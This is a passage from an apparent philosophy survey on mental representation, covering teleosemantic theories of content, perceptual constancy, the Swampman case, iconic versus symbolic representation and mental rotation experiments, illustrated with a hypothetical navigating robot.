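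Fodor discussed this problem himself. In real people many different sights and sounds of dogs lead to D, so no single pattern is the one that all the others depend on. But the patterns do not depend on dogs for their effect either, because if all dogs came to look and sound different, they would stop causing D while the old patterns went on causing it. Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that an electrode in the brain could trigger D whether or not dogs do. It is also hard to see why the effect of foxes should depend on the effect of dogs unless D already means *dog*. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* contains the related criticism that a defender of the theory must show that the dependence holds among the laws that govern real people's thoughts, and cannot rely on imagined cases in which it holds.

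### What the state is for

Dretske's appeal to function is a version of teleosemantics, a family of theories on which content depends on what a state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, is for. Most of these theories define function historically. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so and natural selection kept hearts for that reason. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has this function. A function can therefore go unfulfilled even where nobody intended anything, which is what a natural account of error needs. Function can also determine which of a state's causes it represents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the height of a column of mercury in a tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, and whether the tube is a thermometer or a pressure gauge depends on its function.

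The robot can acquire functions in this way too. Suppose a factory has hundreds of robots whose sensors are wired to their rings at random. Each robot starts from the centre of the floor and carries parcels to eight hatches around the wall, one for each setting of the dial. A machine scraps the robots that miss the hatches and copies the wiring of those that reach them. After enough rounds, the surviving robots have the same wiring that the designer chose, although nobody used a table of units and headings to wire them.

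For Ruth Millikan, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer. What it represents depends on which conditions helped earlier consumers succeed, on the occasions that explain why such consumers still exist. A surviving robot's steering circuit got parcels to the east hatch because unit 3 was high when the robot faced east, so unit 3 represents that the robot faces east. It doesn't represent light on sensor 3, because that light would not have delivered a parcel by itself. If a visitor's torch now sets off unit 3 while the robot faces south, the unit is wrong. Millikan's account therefore addresses both how a state can be wrong and which link in the causal chain it is about.

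Millikan's account also does not require a state to be reliable. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers, which dive for cover. Even if beavers slapped at ten harmless shadows for every wolf, a slap would still represent danger at that place and time, because the real dangers made diving worthwhile. Millikan extends the account to systems of signals, such as the honeybee's dance, in which changes in the signal correspond to changes in what it represents.

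In the toad, the consumer is the mechanism that turns the body and shoots out the tongue. Worm-like shapes helped earlier toads only when the toads could eat them, so on Millikan's theory the T5(2) cells represent food, and they misrepresent the cardboard bar as food. Critics object that the same reasoning makes the content too specific. A meal also failed to help a toad if the food was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the cells represent uninfected food with no crow around. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of signalling anything so specific only if it received signs of it, and it receives none. This reply is not entirely convincing, because if most worms are healthy, the sight of a worm is some evidence of a healthy worm.

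In 1992, Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some of them sensitive to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Because avoiding snorf explains the mutation's success, Millikan's theory implies that the new brain state represents the place as free of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts that the state has this content and argues that a creature can represent something that never causes its states. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not represent food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

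Karen Neander's theory starts from the mechanism that produces a state. A sensory system can have the function of *responding* to something, which means entering a certain state because that thing causes it to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Neander holds that a sensory state R represents C if selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C. She adds a condition to settle which link in the causal chain R represents. Selection must also have favoured the system for producing R in response to links nearer the sense organ, such as the light from C, because this was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse. In the factory, the machine copied wiring that made unit 3 respond to light on sensor 3 because this was a means of making it respond to facing east. Unit 3 therefore represents that the robot faces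 east, as it does on Millikan's account.

The two theories differ on what the toad's cells represent. The toad's visual system is not causally sensitive to whether something is nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. On Neander's theory, the cells represent a small thing moving lengthwise, so a toad that snaps at the cardboard bar has not misrepresented it. But a toad with damage near the tectum that snaps at an experimenter's hand has misrepresented the hand. On the same theory, the kimu represent red.

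Neander argues that her assignment is the one vision science needs, and this seems right. A physiologist has to mention shape and motion to explain why a toad follows a cardboard bar on its side but ignores the same bar on end, since the bar's food value doesn't change. But her view implies that a healthy toad could starve in front of a moving bar without ever being wrong about it. Other philosophers have tried to combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar proposes *small, dark, moving food* for the frog. Manolo Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why the properties of being small, dark, moving and nutritious go together, which gives something like *fly*. Papineau once argued that the content of such a simple creature's states is indeterminate, though he later changed his mind.

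Neander's theory requires a state to be caused by what it represents, but Todd Ganson points out that animals can judge distance from cues that tend to accompany it but that distance does not cause. The theory also does not extend easily to thought, since tomorrow cannot cause a thought that someone has about it today. Neander offered it only as a theory of perception, so this second problem shows that it is incomplete rather than false.

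### Success, feedback and correction

Nicholas Shea's theory also ties content to success, but it doesn't require a separate consumer, which can be hard to find in a brain with so many interconnections. He calls the outcomes that matter *task functions*. A system must produce such an outcome *robustly*, in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but it just about would if it also closed them when the light changed. Some process must also have *stabilized* the outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, a review of Shea's book, illustrates the last of these with earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil better for them.

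A robot that adjusted its own wires after each missed delivery could therefore have states with content, even if no robot had existed before it. Content comes from the correlations or structural correspondences that the system exploits to achieve its task functions. Shea's rule is that the correlations that count are those that "unmediatedly explain" the system's success (quoted in Salay 2021, *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*). Light on sensor 3 explains why the robot reaches the east hatch only because the light correlates with facing east. The robot's heading explains this directly, so the heading is the content.

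The rule seems to favour food or prey in the toad's case, because the shape of a moving thing helps to feed a toad only if the thing is prey. This puts Shea close to Millikan, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether he also inherits the problem of the infected fly. Shea compares explanations that mention content with explanations that trace each small step from cause to effect, and finds that only the former connect a rat's brain activity with the food the rat is trying to reach. Salay accepts that talk of representation is useful here, but complains more generally that Shea assumes the content is really in the brain instead of showing it. Egan, who treats content as a gloss, could accept nearly everything Shea says about which gloss to choose.

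Buckner bases the standard of correctness for a state on how the system is likely to revise it. The state may now respond to a certain collection of features, but on his theory its content is the property that error-correction would make it track better over time in the system's present environment, if the system revised it at all. A child who calls a tiger "kitty" can mean *cat*, even if she has never been able to tell cats from tigers, because learning is likely to bring her use of the word closer to cats.

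The correction does not need a teacher who knows what the state means. Buckner illustrates this with a model of the hippocampus by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers, in which a network predicts its next sensory input from its current one, compares the prediction with what arrives and adjusts its connections. A creature that treats a plastic decoy as a duck will expect quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it has evidence of a mistake without being told that the object is a decoy. The network has fewer internal units than inputs, so it has to treat patterns alike if they predict the same things. Over time this tends to produce states that match stable groupings in the world, such as ducks.

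The factory robot cannot do this, because its wiring is fixed once it leaves the machine. But suppose it had a counter on its wheels that predicted which unit should go high after each turn. A torch would then cause a mismatch between the prediction and the ring. If the robot learned to give less weight to lights that cause such mismatches, its ring would come to track its heading more closely, and Buckner could say that the ring had been about the heading all along.

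Buckner's theory also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food more quickly when another raven is watching, but sceptics say that they respond only to the other bird's gaze. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that a person was hiding. The ravens then hid food themselves in a room with the peephole open, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven next door. They guarded their food as though a visible rival were watching, even though they could see no other bird and so had no gaze to respond to. Buckner concludes that the ravens had represented *seeing* even before they learned about the peephole, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

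Buckner supposes that frogs keep snapping at pellets however often the pellets turn out not to be flies. If so, a frog's state lacks the kind of content his theory explains, though it may have a simpler kind. The same would hold for a toad that never learned from snapping at cardboard. But Lincoln Brower and colleagues reported in 1960 that real toads stung by bumblebees learned to refuse both bumblebees and the harmless flies that mimic them. On Buckner's theory, it would matter a great deal whether such learning corrects the state itself or only the decision to strike.

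One objection is that the theory makes present content depend on the surroundings in which future correction would take place. If the child's family moved to a reserve with many tigers and no cats, her word might be coming to mean *tiger*. Buckner accepts that such cases can arise. His definition also requires error-correction to be *functioning properly*, because a damaged brain may revise its states in any direction. If only a history of selection can explain proper functioning, then his theory still depends partly on the past.

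### How perception keeps hold of distant things

An object 1 metre tall fills an angle of about 5.7 degrees at the eye from 10 metres away, and about 2.9 degrees from 20 metres. Its image on the retina shrinks by half, but it does not look half as tall. This is an example of *perceptual constancy*, in which a perceptual estimate stays roughly the same while the stimulation of the sense organ changes. If θ is the angle, *d* the distance and *s* the height, then

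*s* = 2*d* tan(θ/2).

Halving the angle and doubling the distance leave *s* at about 1 metre, so the height estimate is invariant under changes of distance.

The visual system can use this relation only if it also estimates distance, which the size of the image does not reveal. A small object nearby can cast the same image as a large one far away. Dupre's *Correspondence and Construction* describes one clue to distance. Pebbles on a beach are roughly the same size, but the images of distant pebbles are smaller and more blurred. The visual system treats this gradual change as a sign of a surface stretching away, although an upright picture with large pebbles at the bottom and small ones at the top would cast the same pattern. Tyler Burge calls the rules that lead from stimulation to such estimates *formation principles*, and they can produce errors. If the system takes an object at 20 metres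 to be only 10 metres away, the formula gives a height of half a metre. The estimate is wrong about the object even though the retina has responded correctly to the light.

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge uses constancy to distinguish perception from mere sensory response. Dupre's example of mere response is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims differently according to the chemicals that have just reached its receptors. Biologists can explain its movements by those chemicals alone. But the image on the retina does not explain why someone reaches 40 centimetres for a cup, because a larger cup farther away could cast the same image. The cup's actual distance explains why the reach succeeds.

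Burge rejects teleosemantics, but *Perceptual representations* (Schulte 2015) combined some of his ideas with a theory like Neander's. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) then used constancy to solve the distality problem. In Schulte's account, a perception represents what a mechanism has the function of responding to, and this content is distal only if the mechanism is a constancy mechanism. When the same height estimate results from an angle of 5.7 degrees on one occasion and 2.9 degrees on another, the object's height is a better candidate for the estimate's content than either angle, because the height was the same both times.

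The robot's ring shows why ignoring some differences in stimulation is not enough to give a state distal content. Unit 3 goes high whether the lamp is bright or dim, but sensor 3 has the most light in both cases, so the light at the sensor remains a good candidate for what the unit represents. It would no longer fit if the ring could also use the wheel counter to keep unit 3 high after someone switched off the lamp. The case for distal content is stronger in the toad. Ewert and Gebauer reported in 1973 that toads choose prey by its real size and not just by the visual angle it fills, at least over short distances. The toad's estimate of size is therefore a better candidate for having distal content than the firing of a cell that responds to the angle.

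Constancy does not remove every proximal candidate. The height estimate could still be said to represent "5.7 degrees with signs of nearness, or 2.9 degrees with signs of farness, or ...". Schulte excludes such lists by requiring the represented property to be reasonably natural. It is hard to see how any theory could do without some preference for heights over long lists of angles, though this requirement may look like a rule introduced just to get the right answer. Justin Garson argued that Schulte's solution is a restricted version of Dretske's, in which an animal learns new signs of the same thing, and that Schulte gives no reason for the restriction. Schulte defends the constancy requirement in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022). The requirement has the advantage of covering inborn perception, which Dretske's learning requirement left out.

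Smell and colour are harder cases. If smell has no constancies, then by Burge's criterion smelling smoke represents nothing, and he accepts this for the chemical senses. The philosopher William Lycan holds that smell does represent. Colour has a well-known constancy, since a white shirt looks white at noon and in lamplight, but philosophers disagree about which property of the shirt stays the same. Lance Balthazar uses colour constancy and the chemistry of colour to challenge Schulte in a paper listed on PhilArchive as forthcoming. Dupre uses colour vision and speech perception to raise the broader worry that some perceptual categories may match nothing outside the perceiver. If so, a constancy mechanism can produce a steady estimate even when there is no distal property for the estimate to represent.

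### An accidental duplicate

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that a freak accident in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. Swampman, the copy, walks home and makes jokes, and his friends notice no difference. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no part of him has a function if functions are defined by history. The usual versions of teleosemantics therefore imply that he has no beliefs, that he sees nothing, and that his jokes are not about anything, which many people find absurd.

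Fodor's theory does not have this consequence, because the dependence between laws can hold in Swampman from the start. Some teleosemanticists avoid it by changing the definition of function. Bence Nanay says a part has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever happened in the past. Swampman's heart then has a function immediately, and so do his visual states. But critics have attacked this definition, and "would contribute" does not specify which imagined circumstances count.

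Millikan and Neander keep the requirement that beliefs depend on history and reject the intuition that Swampman has them. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H<sub>2</sub>O, but they were not imagining a real possibility, because water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Millikan and Neander argue that we can imagine Swampman with beliefs in the same way, though a creature without the right history could not have them. Biology already has kinds that depend on history. For example, an animal is another's offspring because of its origin, not its resemblance to the parent. The comparison shows that the view is coherent, but not that belief is also a kind that depends on history. Consciousness makes the view harder to accept. If Swampman has the same brain as Davidson, he may well have an experience of red, and that experience is difficult to describe without saying that something looks red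 to him.

Papineau replies that Swampman may have beliefs but is irrelevant, because teleosemantics is about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no swamp people. Schulte and other critics think this concedes too much, since a theory that reduces belief to selected function should not allow belief without selected function.

According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content when he first appears, but holds that he can acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The same would be true of a robot that fell together by accident in a scrapyard with all the right wires. At first, its third unit would just be a unit at five volts. If the robot then used the ring to find a charging point and kept running as a result, facing east would begin to explain its survival. This account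 is more believable than one on which Swampman never has beliefs, but it still implies that he has no thoughts about the swamp in his first moments, even though his brain is a perfect copy of Davidson's.

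## Iconic representation, in which the vehicle is structured like its object

Theories that appeal to function or correction mostly assign content to one state at a time. On these theories, the designer could have arranged the robot's eight units in any order on its chassis without changing what they represent. But many familiar representations seem to depend on relations among their vehicles. In a mercury thermometer, a taller column stands for a higher temperature. On a map of a town, the dot for the station lies between the dots for the church and the mill because the station itself lies between them. Philosophers call such representations *iconic* or *analog* and contrast them with *symbolic* ones, such as words and numerals. On a digital thermometer, for example, the numerals do not get taller as the temperature rises.

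### Why plain likeness is not enough

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman attacked the old idea that a picture represents a thing by resembling it. Resemblance is symmetric and representation is not, since a portrait represents the Duke of Wellington but he does not represent the portrait. Everything also resembles itself more than it resembles anything else, though few things represent themselves. And a painting of a castle resembles another painting more than it resembles a castle, yet it represents the castle.

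*Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on Goodman's book, contains his argument that there is no single way an object is, so a defender can't explain a faithful picture as one that copies its object as it is. The Duke is a man, a mass of cells and a retired general, and no painter can copy all of these at once. Copying only how he looks doesn't help much, because he might look very odd to a drunk peering at him through a raindrop, and no one would call an exact copy of that look a realistic portrait.

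Resemblance is even less promising for mental representation, because a person who sees a red square does not have a red, square patch of brain. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman accepted this point. They thought that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but that it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this kind of match *second-order isomorphism*. The relations among the vehicles correspond to the relations among the objects, whether or not the vehicles look like the objects. Harnad's icons, which keep the shape of the pattern at the sense organ, are closer to a first-order match, in which a vehicle shares a property with its object.

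Shepard and Chipman tested the idea with the shapes of fifteen American states. People first ranked all 105 pairs of states by similarity of shape from the names alone, so they had to recall or imagine the outlines. Then they ranked the pairs again from drawings. The two rankings agreed closely, which supports a match between imagined and seen shapes. But the experiment compared only judgements, so it does not show which relations in the brain are responsible.

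### Mappings that keep an order

Mathematicians have exact terms for a match between relations. The table shows three thermometers, each pairing three temperatures with column heights.

| Temperature | Ordinary thermometer | Coarse thermometer | Scrambled thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 2 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| 20 °C | 4 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm |
| 30 °C | 6 cm | 4 cm | 2 cm |

Let *m* be the mapping from temperatures to heights. It runs from the world to the vehicles, the opposite direction to the designer's table for the robot. It is a *homomorphism* for the relation "no greater than" if, for any temperatures *a* and *b*,

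whenever *a* ≤ *b*, *m*(*a*) ≤ *m*(*b*).

The ordinary and coarse thermometers both meet this condition. The scrambled one does not, because it gives 10 °C a height of 4 and 30 °C a height of only 2. In an *isomorphism*, each temperature must also have its own height, with no height left over, and the heights must stand in the relation *only* if the temperatures do. The ordinary thermometer is an isomorphism, but the coarse one is not, because it gives 20 °C and 30 °C the same height. Only one of the six one-to-one pairings of three temperatures with three heights keeps the order.

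Isomorphism is too strict a requirement for many ordinary instruments. Corey Maley, in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* (2023), gives the example of a watch whose second hand ticks once a second. The hand has 60 positions, and a minute contains far more than 60 moments, so no mapping between them can be one to one. A homomorphism allows many moments to share a position. It also accounts for *resolution*, the smallest difference an instrument can register. If the hand has moved, time has passed, but a little time can pass without the hand moving.

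Goodman's problem of symmetry remains at the second order. Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, has objected that if heights are isomorphic to temperatures, then temperatures are also isomorphic to heights, yet temperatures do not represent heights. Maley replies that a mapping is a function, and a function has a direction. The mapping from temperatures to heights has an inverse, but the inverse is a different function. This is mathematically correct, so a definition of analog representation can use such mappings without contradiction. However, both functions exist whenever there is an isomorphism, so something else has to explain why the column represents the temperature and not the other way round.

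Another difficulty is that relations are easy to invent. Suppose someone decrees that 4 cm "precedes" 6 cm and that 6 cm "precedes" 2 cm. The scrambled thermometer now preserves an order, because temperatures that come earlier on the scale have heights that come earlier in the decree. Maley uses a similar example in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026) to argue that the relation must be natural, meaning the order that magnitudes such as heights and temperatures already have. Without such a restriction, structural correspondence could become trivial. The philosopher Alistair Isaac, however, considers one famous version of this worry misguided, because it treats isomorphism as merely having the same number of elements.

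### What makes a representation iconic

Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish iconic from symbolic representations. According to Clarke (2021), in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, Fodor proposed the *picture principle*, on which if P is an icon of X, "parts of P are pictures of parts of X". The principle fits photographs well. If someone cuts the tail out of a photograph of a cat, the scrap still shows a tail. A sentence doesn't divide this way, since "the cat is on" is part of "the cat is on the mat" but doesn't represent any part of the scene.

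The principle is hard to apply to magnitudes. A column of mercury 6 cm high contains a column 2 cm high, but a temperature of 30 degrees is not made up of smaller temperatures the way a cat is made up of a tail, legs and other parts. Christopher Peacocke describes the opposite case, in which the object has parts and the vehicle doesn't. A brain might represent how long something lasts by how fast certain neurons fire. A long interval contains shorter ones, but a rate of 50 spikes per second does not have a rate of 17 spikes per second as a part. Some philosophers call these cases analog magnitude representations and don't count them as iconic. John Kulvicki keeps the principle but redefines "part" so that a less specific version of a representation can count as one.

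Maley begins with the thermometer and extends his account to the photograph. He defines a representation as analog if some magnitude of the vehicle, such as its height, specifies the magnitude it represents and varies monotonically with it. The mapping must also be a homomorphism. The definition includes a watch whose hands move in discrete ticks, since an analog representation need not be continuous. It excludes the digital thermometer, because a change from "33" to "34" replaces one pattern with another that is neither larger nor smaller in any relevant respect.

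Maley extends the definition by asking what the magnitude varies *with respect to*. The height of a thermometer's column varies with respect to time. The grey level of a photograph varies with respect to horizontal and vertical position, and a video adds time as a third dimension. A greyscale photograph therefore preserves two structures. The positions of its points match those of points in the scene, and the grey level at each point matches the brightness there. A simple floor plan preserves only the positions, since the shade of a "you are here" dot doesn't represent anything.

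In *Structural and Analog Representation* (2026), Maley argues that structural representation, as cognitive scientists use the term, is the same thing as analog representation. Marco Facchin had argued that the term covers four different things, including maps, which are single vehicles, and spaces, such as the range of heights in a thermometer, where each height is a separate vehicle. Maley replies that a large array of thermometers is a weather map, so on Facchin's account one thermometer would count as many vehicles and thousands of them as one. This is a good reason to doubt the boundary between maps and spaces. Some of the brain's representations pose more difficulty for Maley's thesis. His simplest example is the map in the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring areas of the visual field. But this map stretches the centre of the field enormously, so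 distances in the cortex are a poor guide to distances in the scene. He also cites the rat's place cells, though cells that lie side by side in the hippocampus often respond to places that are far apart. If place cells have the right structure, it lies in some relation other than their position in the tissue.

The robot's ring raises a smaller problem for Maley's definition. Headings have no lowest or highest value, and one step clockwise from 315 degrees is 0 degrees, so a magnitude that only increases as the robot turns clockwise cannot return to its starting value. A clock face has the same problem at twelve. One can apply the definition to a single turn at a time, or replace "greater than" with "one step clockwise from", a relation the ring preserves all the way round. The second option seems better, but it drops the requirement that the relation be an order from less to more.

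### Rules for reading a vehicle

The definitions so far depend on which vehicles go with which contents. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, argue that it also matters *how* a system pairs them. In a thermometer they call "Lucky Scrambled", someone assigns 100 temperatures to 100 heights one by one at random and, by an extraordinary accident, gets the pairing that an ordinary thermometer has. They consider this system symbolic, even though the list of pairs is exactly the same. To support the distinction they compare two formulas,

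*f*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup> and *g*(*x*) = √[(*x*<sup>2</sup> + 3)(*x*<sup>2</sup> − 2) + (6 − *x*<sup>2</sup>)].

Everything under the square root cancels except *x*<sup>4</sup>, so *f* and *g* always give the same result, though by different steps. On Lee and colleagues' theory, an analog system has interpretive rules that map structure among the vehicles to structure among the contents. Lee and colleagues also allow systems to be analog by degrees, with separate measures that they call analog mirroring, purity and mass, so a mapping that goes wrong at only one place may still be nearly analog.

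Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, also looks to the rules. He imagines two people who use a dial to report how much water is in a tank that holds up to four gallons. In the first system, 0 degrees means no gallons, 45 degrees means one gallon and so on up to 180 degrees, so a single rule covers every setting:

gallons = angle ÷ 45.

In the second system, the roll of a die decides which amount each angle represents. The users need a list of five separate rules, which might pair 90 degrees with no gallons and 180 degrees with one gallon. Each rule would make sense without the others. The first system's rule is *uniform* and uses the sign's own angle to calculate the content. Someone who knows what 0 and 45 degrees mean in the first system can work out what 90 degrees means, whereas a user of the second system has to look it up.

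Most real systems lie between these extremes. On a seating chart, the names are symbols, because no general rule leads from the letters of "Katie" to Katie, but the layout of the names is iconic. On Greenberg's account, the robot's three binary switches also seem mixed, because a list gives each switch the value 0 or 1, and then one arithmetical rule turns the three values into a heading. Maley would not call the switches analog, since the pattern 100 is no larger than 011.

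Such rules are easier to find in a system of communication than in a brain, which has no written instructions. Lee and colleagues deliberately say little about what rules are. One way to make the distinction concrete for the robot is to look at its steering circuit. The original circuit turns the robot until the chosen unit goes high, and it would work just as well if the units were in a scrambled order. Suppose the designer replaces it with a circuit that counts the places between the active unit and the chosen one and turns the robot that many steps. This circuit depends on the order of the units in the ring, so scrambling them would send the robot the wrong way. Both circuits have the same pairing of units and headings, but only the second uses it in anything like Greenberg's uniform way.

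Ned Block builds this sort of dependence into his definition of iconicity. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), he argues that perception is iconic in the sense of "analog tracking and mirroring". Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, traces the idea to Shepard and Chipman and sets out its three conditions. Differences among the representations must have the function of responding to differences in the environment, with sensitivity to the size of those differences. Changes in the representation must have the function of changing the represented situation by a corresponding amount. And relations among the representations must mirror relations among the properties they represent. A thermometer can meet these conditions because we designed it to. Peacocke's firing rates also meet them if they have the right functions, even though they have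 no parts.

Block's conditions are hard to apply to categories. He thinks that people can see something *as a face* or hear a sound *as a "t"*, but one face is not more of a face than another, so the vehicle seems to have no degrees to mirror. One reply Gross considers is that the perceptual system may represent degrees of facehood, even if our words and thoughts do not. Another is that Block could drop degrees and require only a family of representations whose relations match those of a family of properties. Speech sounds could then count as iconic because they occupy places in a space of sounds, just as one village can be nearer to a border than another without being in its country to a greater degree. But this leaves what Gross calls "loners", such as the representation of something as an object at all, which belong to no family whose other members are easy to name. If a single representation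 can count as a family, words meet the definition too.

### Icons in early vision

Fodor and others appealed to picture-like representations to explain why people spot a single red shape among green ones as fast in a display of thirty items as in one of three. A written description of the larger display would be longer and presumably slower to make and check, but a photograph of thirty people needs no more paper than a photograph of three.

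Clarke argues that this explanation predicts too much. Fodor's followers add a *holism principle*, according to which the part of an icon that shows an item's colour also shows its shape and orientation. If it is enough for the icon to show what makes an item different, then the only line in a display that is both grey and horizontal should also stand out, even when some of the other lines are grey and others are horizontal. But it doesn't, and people take longer to find it as the display grows. One could answer that the icon contains the information but the mechanism that reads it is slow to find combinations. Clarke points out that the reading mechanism, rather than the icon, would then explain the speed of the easier search.

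Illusory conjunctions are stronger evidence. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt flashed three coloured letters, such as a blue T, a green X and a red O, for about a fifth of a second while people were attending to something else. People often reported a blue O or a red T, but were much less likely to report letters or colours that had not been there. A photograph could hardly show the O in the T's colour. Clarke instead proposes an "Analogue Map", which is laid out like a map but lets early vision record colour and shape separately.

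Quilty-Dunn, in *Visual Icons* (2026), defends a more picture-like view. He collects five properties that philosophers and scientists have used to identify icons: item-richness (the icon represents many items), feature-richness (it represents many features), spatiotemporal composition (it is built up over space and time), holistic composition (it combines features as Fodor's followers suppose) and analog primitives. He argues that these properties occur together in an early stage of vision that represents whole scenes, which suggests that icons are a natural kind rather than a loose family. His explanation resembles Maley's analysis of the photograph. Every point in a visual icon must have a location, and no location occurs twice, whereas a colour can occur in many places or not at all. The icon assigns these optional features to the required locations.

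There is also evidence that people briefly store something image-like after a display disappears. In 1960 George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People could report only four or five of the letters. But when a tone sounded just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to report, they could report about three of that row's four letters. They did not know the row in advance, so about nine of the twelve letters must have been briefly available. Quilty-Dunn, in *Is Iconic Memory Iconic?*, argues that this store contains image-like representations. Sperling's result alone shows that the store has a large capacity, which is compatible with other formats. Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum have questioned whether the store is separate from longer-lasting visual memory.

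### Rotating a shape in the mind

The best-known evidence for a match between internal and external relations comes from an experiment that Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971. They showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed a solid object made of ten cubes, joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed only in orientation. In the other half, one was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could align them. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different" as quickly as they could. The objects in the "same" pairs differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20.

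The time people took to answer "same" rose in almost a straight line, from about 1 second when the orientations matched to more than 4 seconds when they differed by 180 degrees. If θ is the angle in degrees, the average time was roughly

*t* = 1 + θ/60 seconds.

People took about 2 seconds when the two objects differed by 60 degrees in orientation and about 3 seconds when they differed by 120 degrees, as if they were turning one object at about 60 degrees per second until it lined up with the other. The participants said this was what they did.

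Some of the pairs differed by a rotation in the plane of the page, like a turn of a clock hand, and others by a rotation in depth. Rotation in depth changes a drawing in complicated ways, hiding some faces of the object and revealing others. Yet the times rose at much the same rate for both. This suggests that people were working with representations of solid objects rather than of the flat drawings they saw.

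In 1976, Lynn Cooper tested whether an imagined rotation passes through the angles in between, which a straight-line graph of response time against angle does not prove. She asked people to imagine a flat shape turning at their usual speed, which she had already measured, and interrupted them with a test shape. They answered fastest when the test shape had the orientation that their imagined one should have reached, and more slowly the further it was from that orientation. In 1979, Geoffrey Hinton accepted that Shepard and his colleagues had shown that the intermediate states of the representation correspond to intermediate orientations of the object. He added that this did not show that the representations have the same spatial form as the object, and that Shepard recognized this.

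Hinton also gave a demonstration that is hard to reconcile with the idea of a complete inner model. People are asked to imagine a wire cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and to point to the remaining corners. Most point to four corners in a level square, but there are six, three at one height and three at another. Someone mentally turning a faithful model of a cube would find all six. The mistake makes more sense if people remember a cube partly through a description, such as "a square above a square", which no longer fits when the cube tilts.

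Zenon Pylyshyn explained such experiments differently. People know that a real object takes longer to turn through a larger angle. If they take the task to be imagining what they would see, they will use this *tacit knowledge*, which they may not be able to put into words, to make the imagined turn last the right length of time. The times then reflect what people believe about rotation and need not tell us anything about the format of their representations. He compared this with imagining a yellow filter sliding over a blue one, where the colour a person imagines in the overlap depends on their beliefs about filters rather than on an optical property of the brain.

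The reply is persuasive for tasks in which experimenters tell people to imagine a movement, such as Cooper's. It is weaker for Shepard and Metzler's task, because participants only had to judge whether two shapes were the same and had every reason to avoid slowly imagining a rotation if they could. Another of Pylyshyn's arguments applies more directly to this task. In 1979 he reported that the apparent speed of rotation depended on what people had to compare after turning a figure, especially on how naturally a test piece fitted into it. That would be odd if people were simply turning a rigid picture, but they could still be rotating the figure in a more piecemeal way.

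Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues reported in 1995 that when people with their eyes closed imagined objects at different sizes, activity in the primary visual cortex shifted to the places that respond when people see objects of those sizes. In 1999 they found that magnetic stimulation over this area slowed people's answers to questions about patterns they were imagining. But some people with severe damage to the primary visual cortex still report vivid images, so imagery doesn't always need that area. In 2008, Jeffrey Zacks compared many imaging studies of mental rotation and found that the parietal cortex, further forward in the brain, was active most consistently. It contains maps of space, which fits an analog account. Motor areas were also active in many of the studies, which suggests that people sometimes imagine turning an object by hand.

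In 1989, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues came closer to observing a rotation. They trained a monkey to move a handle at 90 degrees to the direction of a light. Each neuron they recorded in the motor cortex had a preferred direction, and they combined these directions in proportion to the neurons' activity to calculate a single direction for the whole group. This direction started near that of the light and turned towards that of the required movement. However, Paul Cisek and Stephen Scott showed that the calculation would give a similar result if neurons for the light's direction became less active while neurons for the movement's direction became more active, even if neurons for the directions in between never became more active. The calculated direction therefore can't show whether the brain passes through the intermediate directions, because that depends on which neurons are active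 during the turn.

Pylyshyn never accepted that activity in a visual map settles what format mental images have, since the brain might not use the map's layout. In *Depicting second-order isomorphism and “depictive” representations*, Amiri and Marsolek (2003) focus on his demand for a kind of first-order isomorphism between images and what they depict. Shepard and Chipman's proposal offers a way to reject that demand. The reaction times are hard to explain unless representations of nearby orientations are more closely related than those of distant ones, but they don't require anything in the brain to turn. The brain studies make this relation among representations more plausible, but they don't establish that people look at an inner picture.

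### How content is carried and what fixes it

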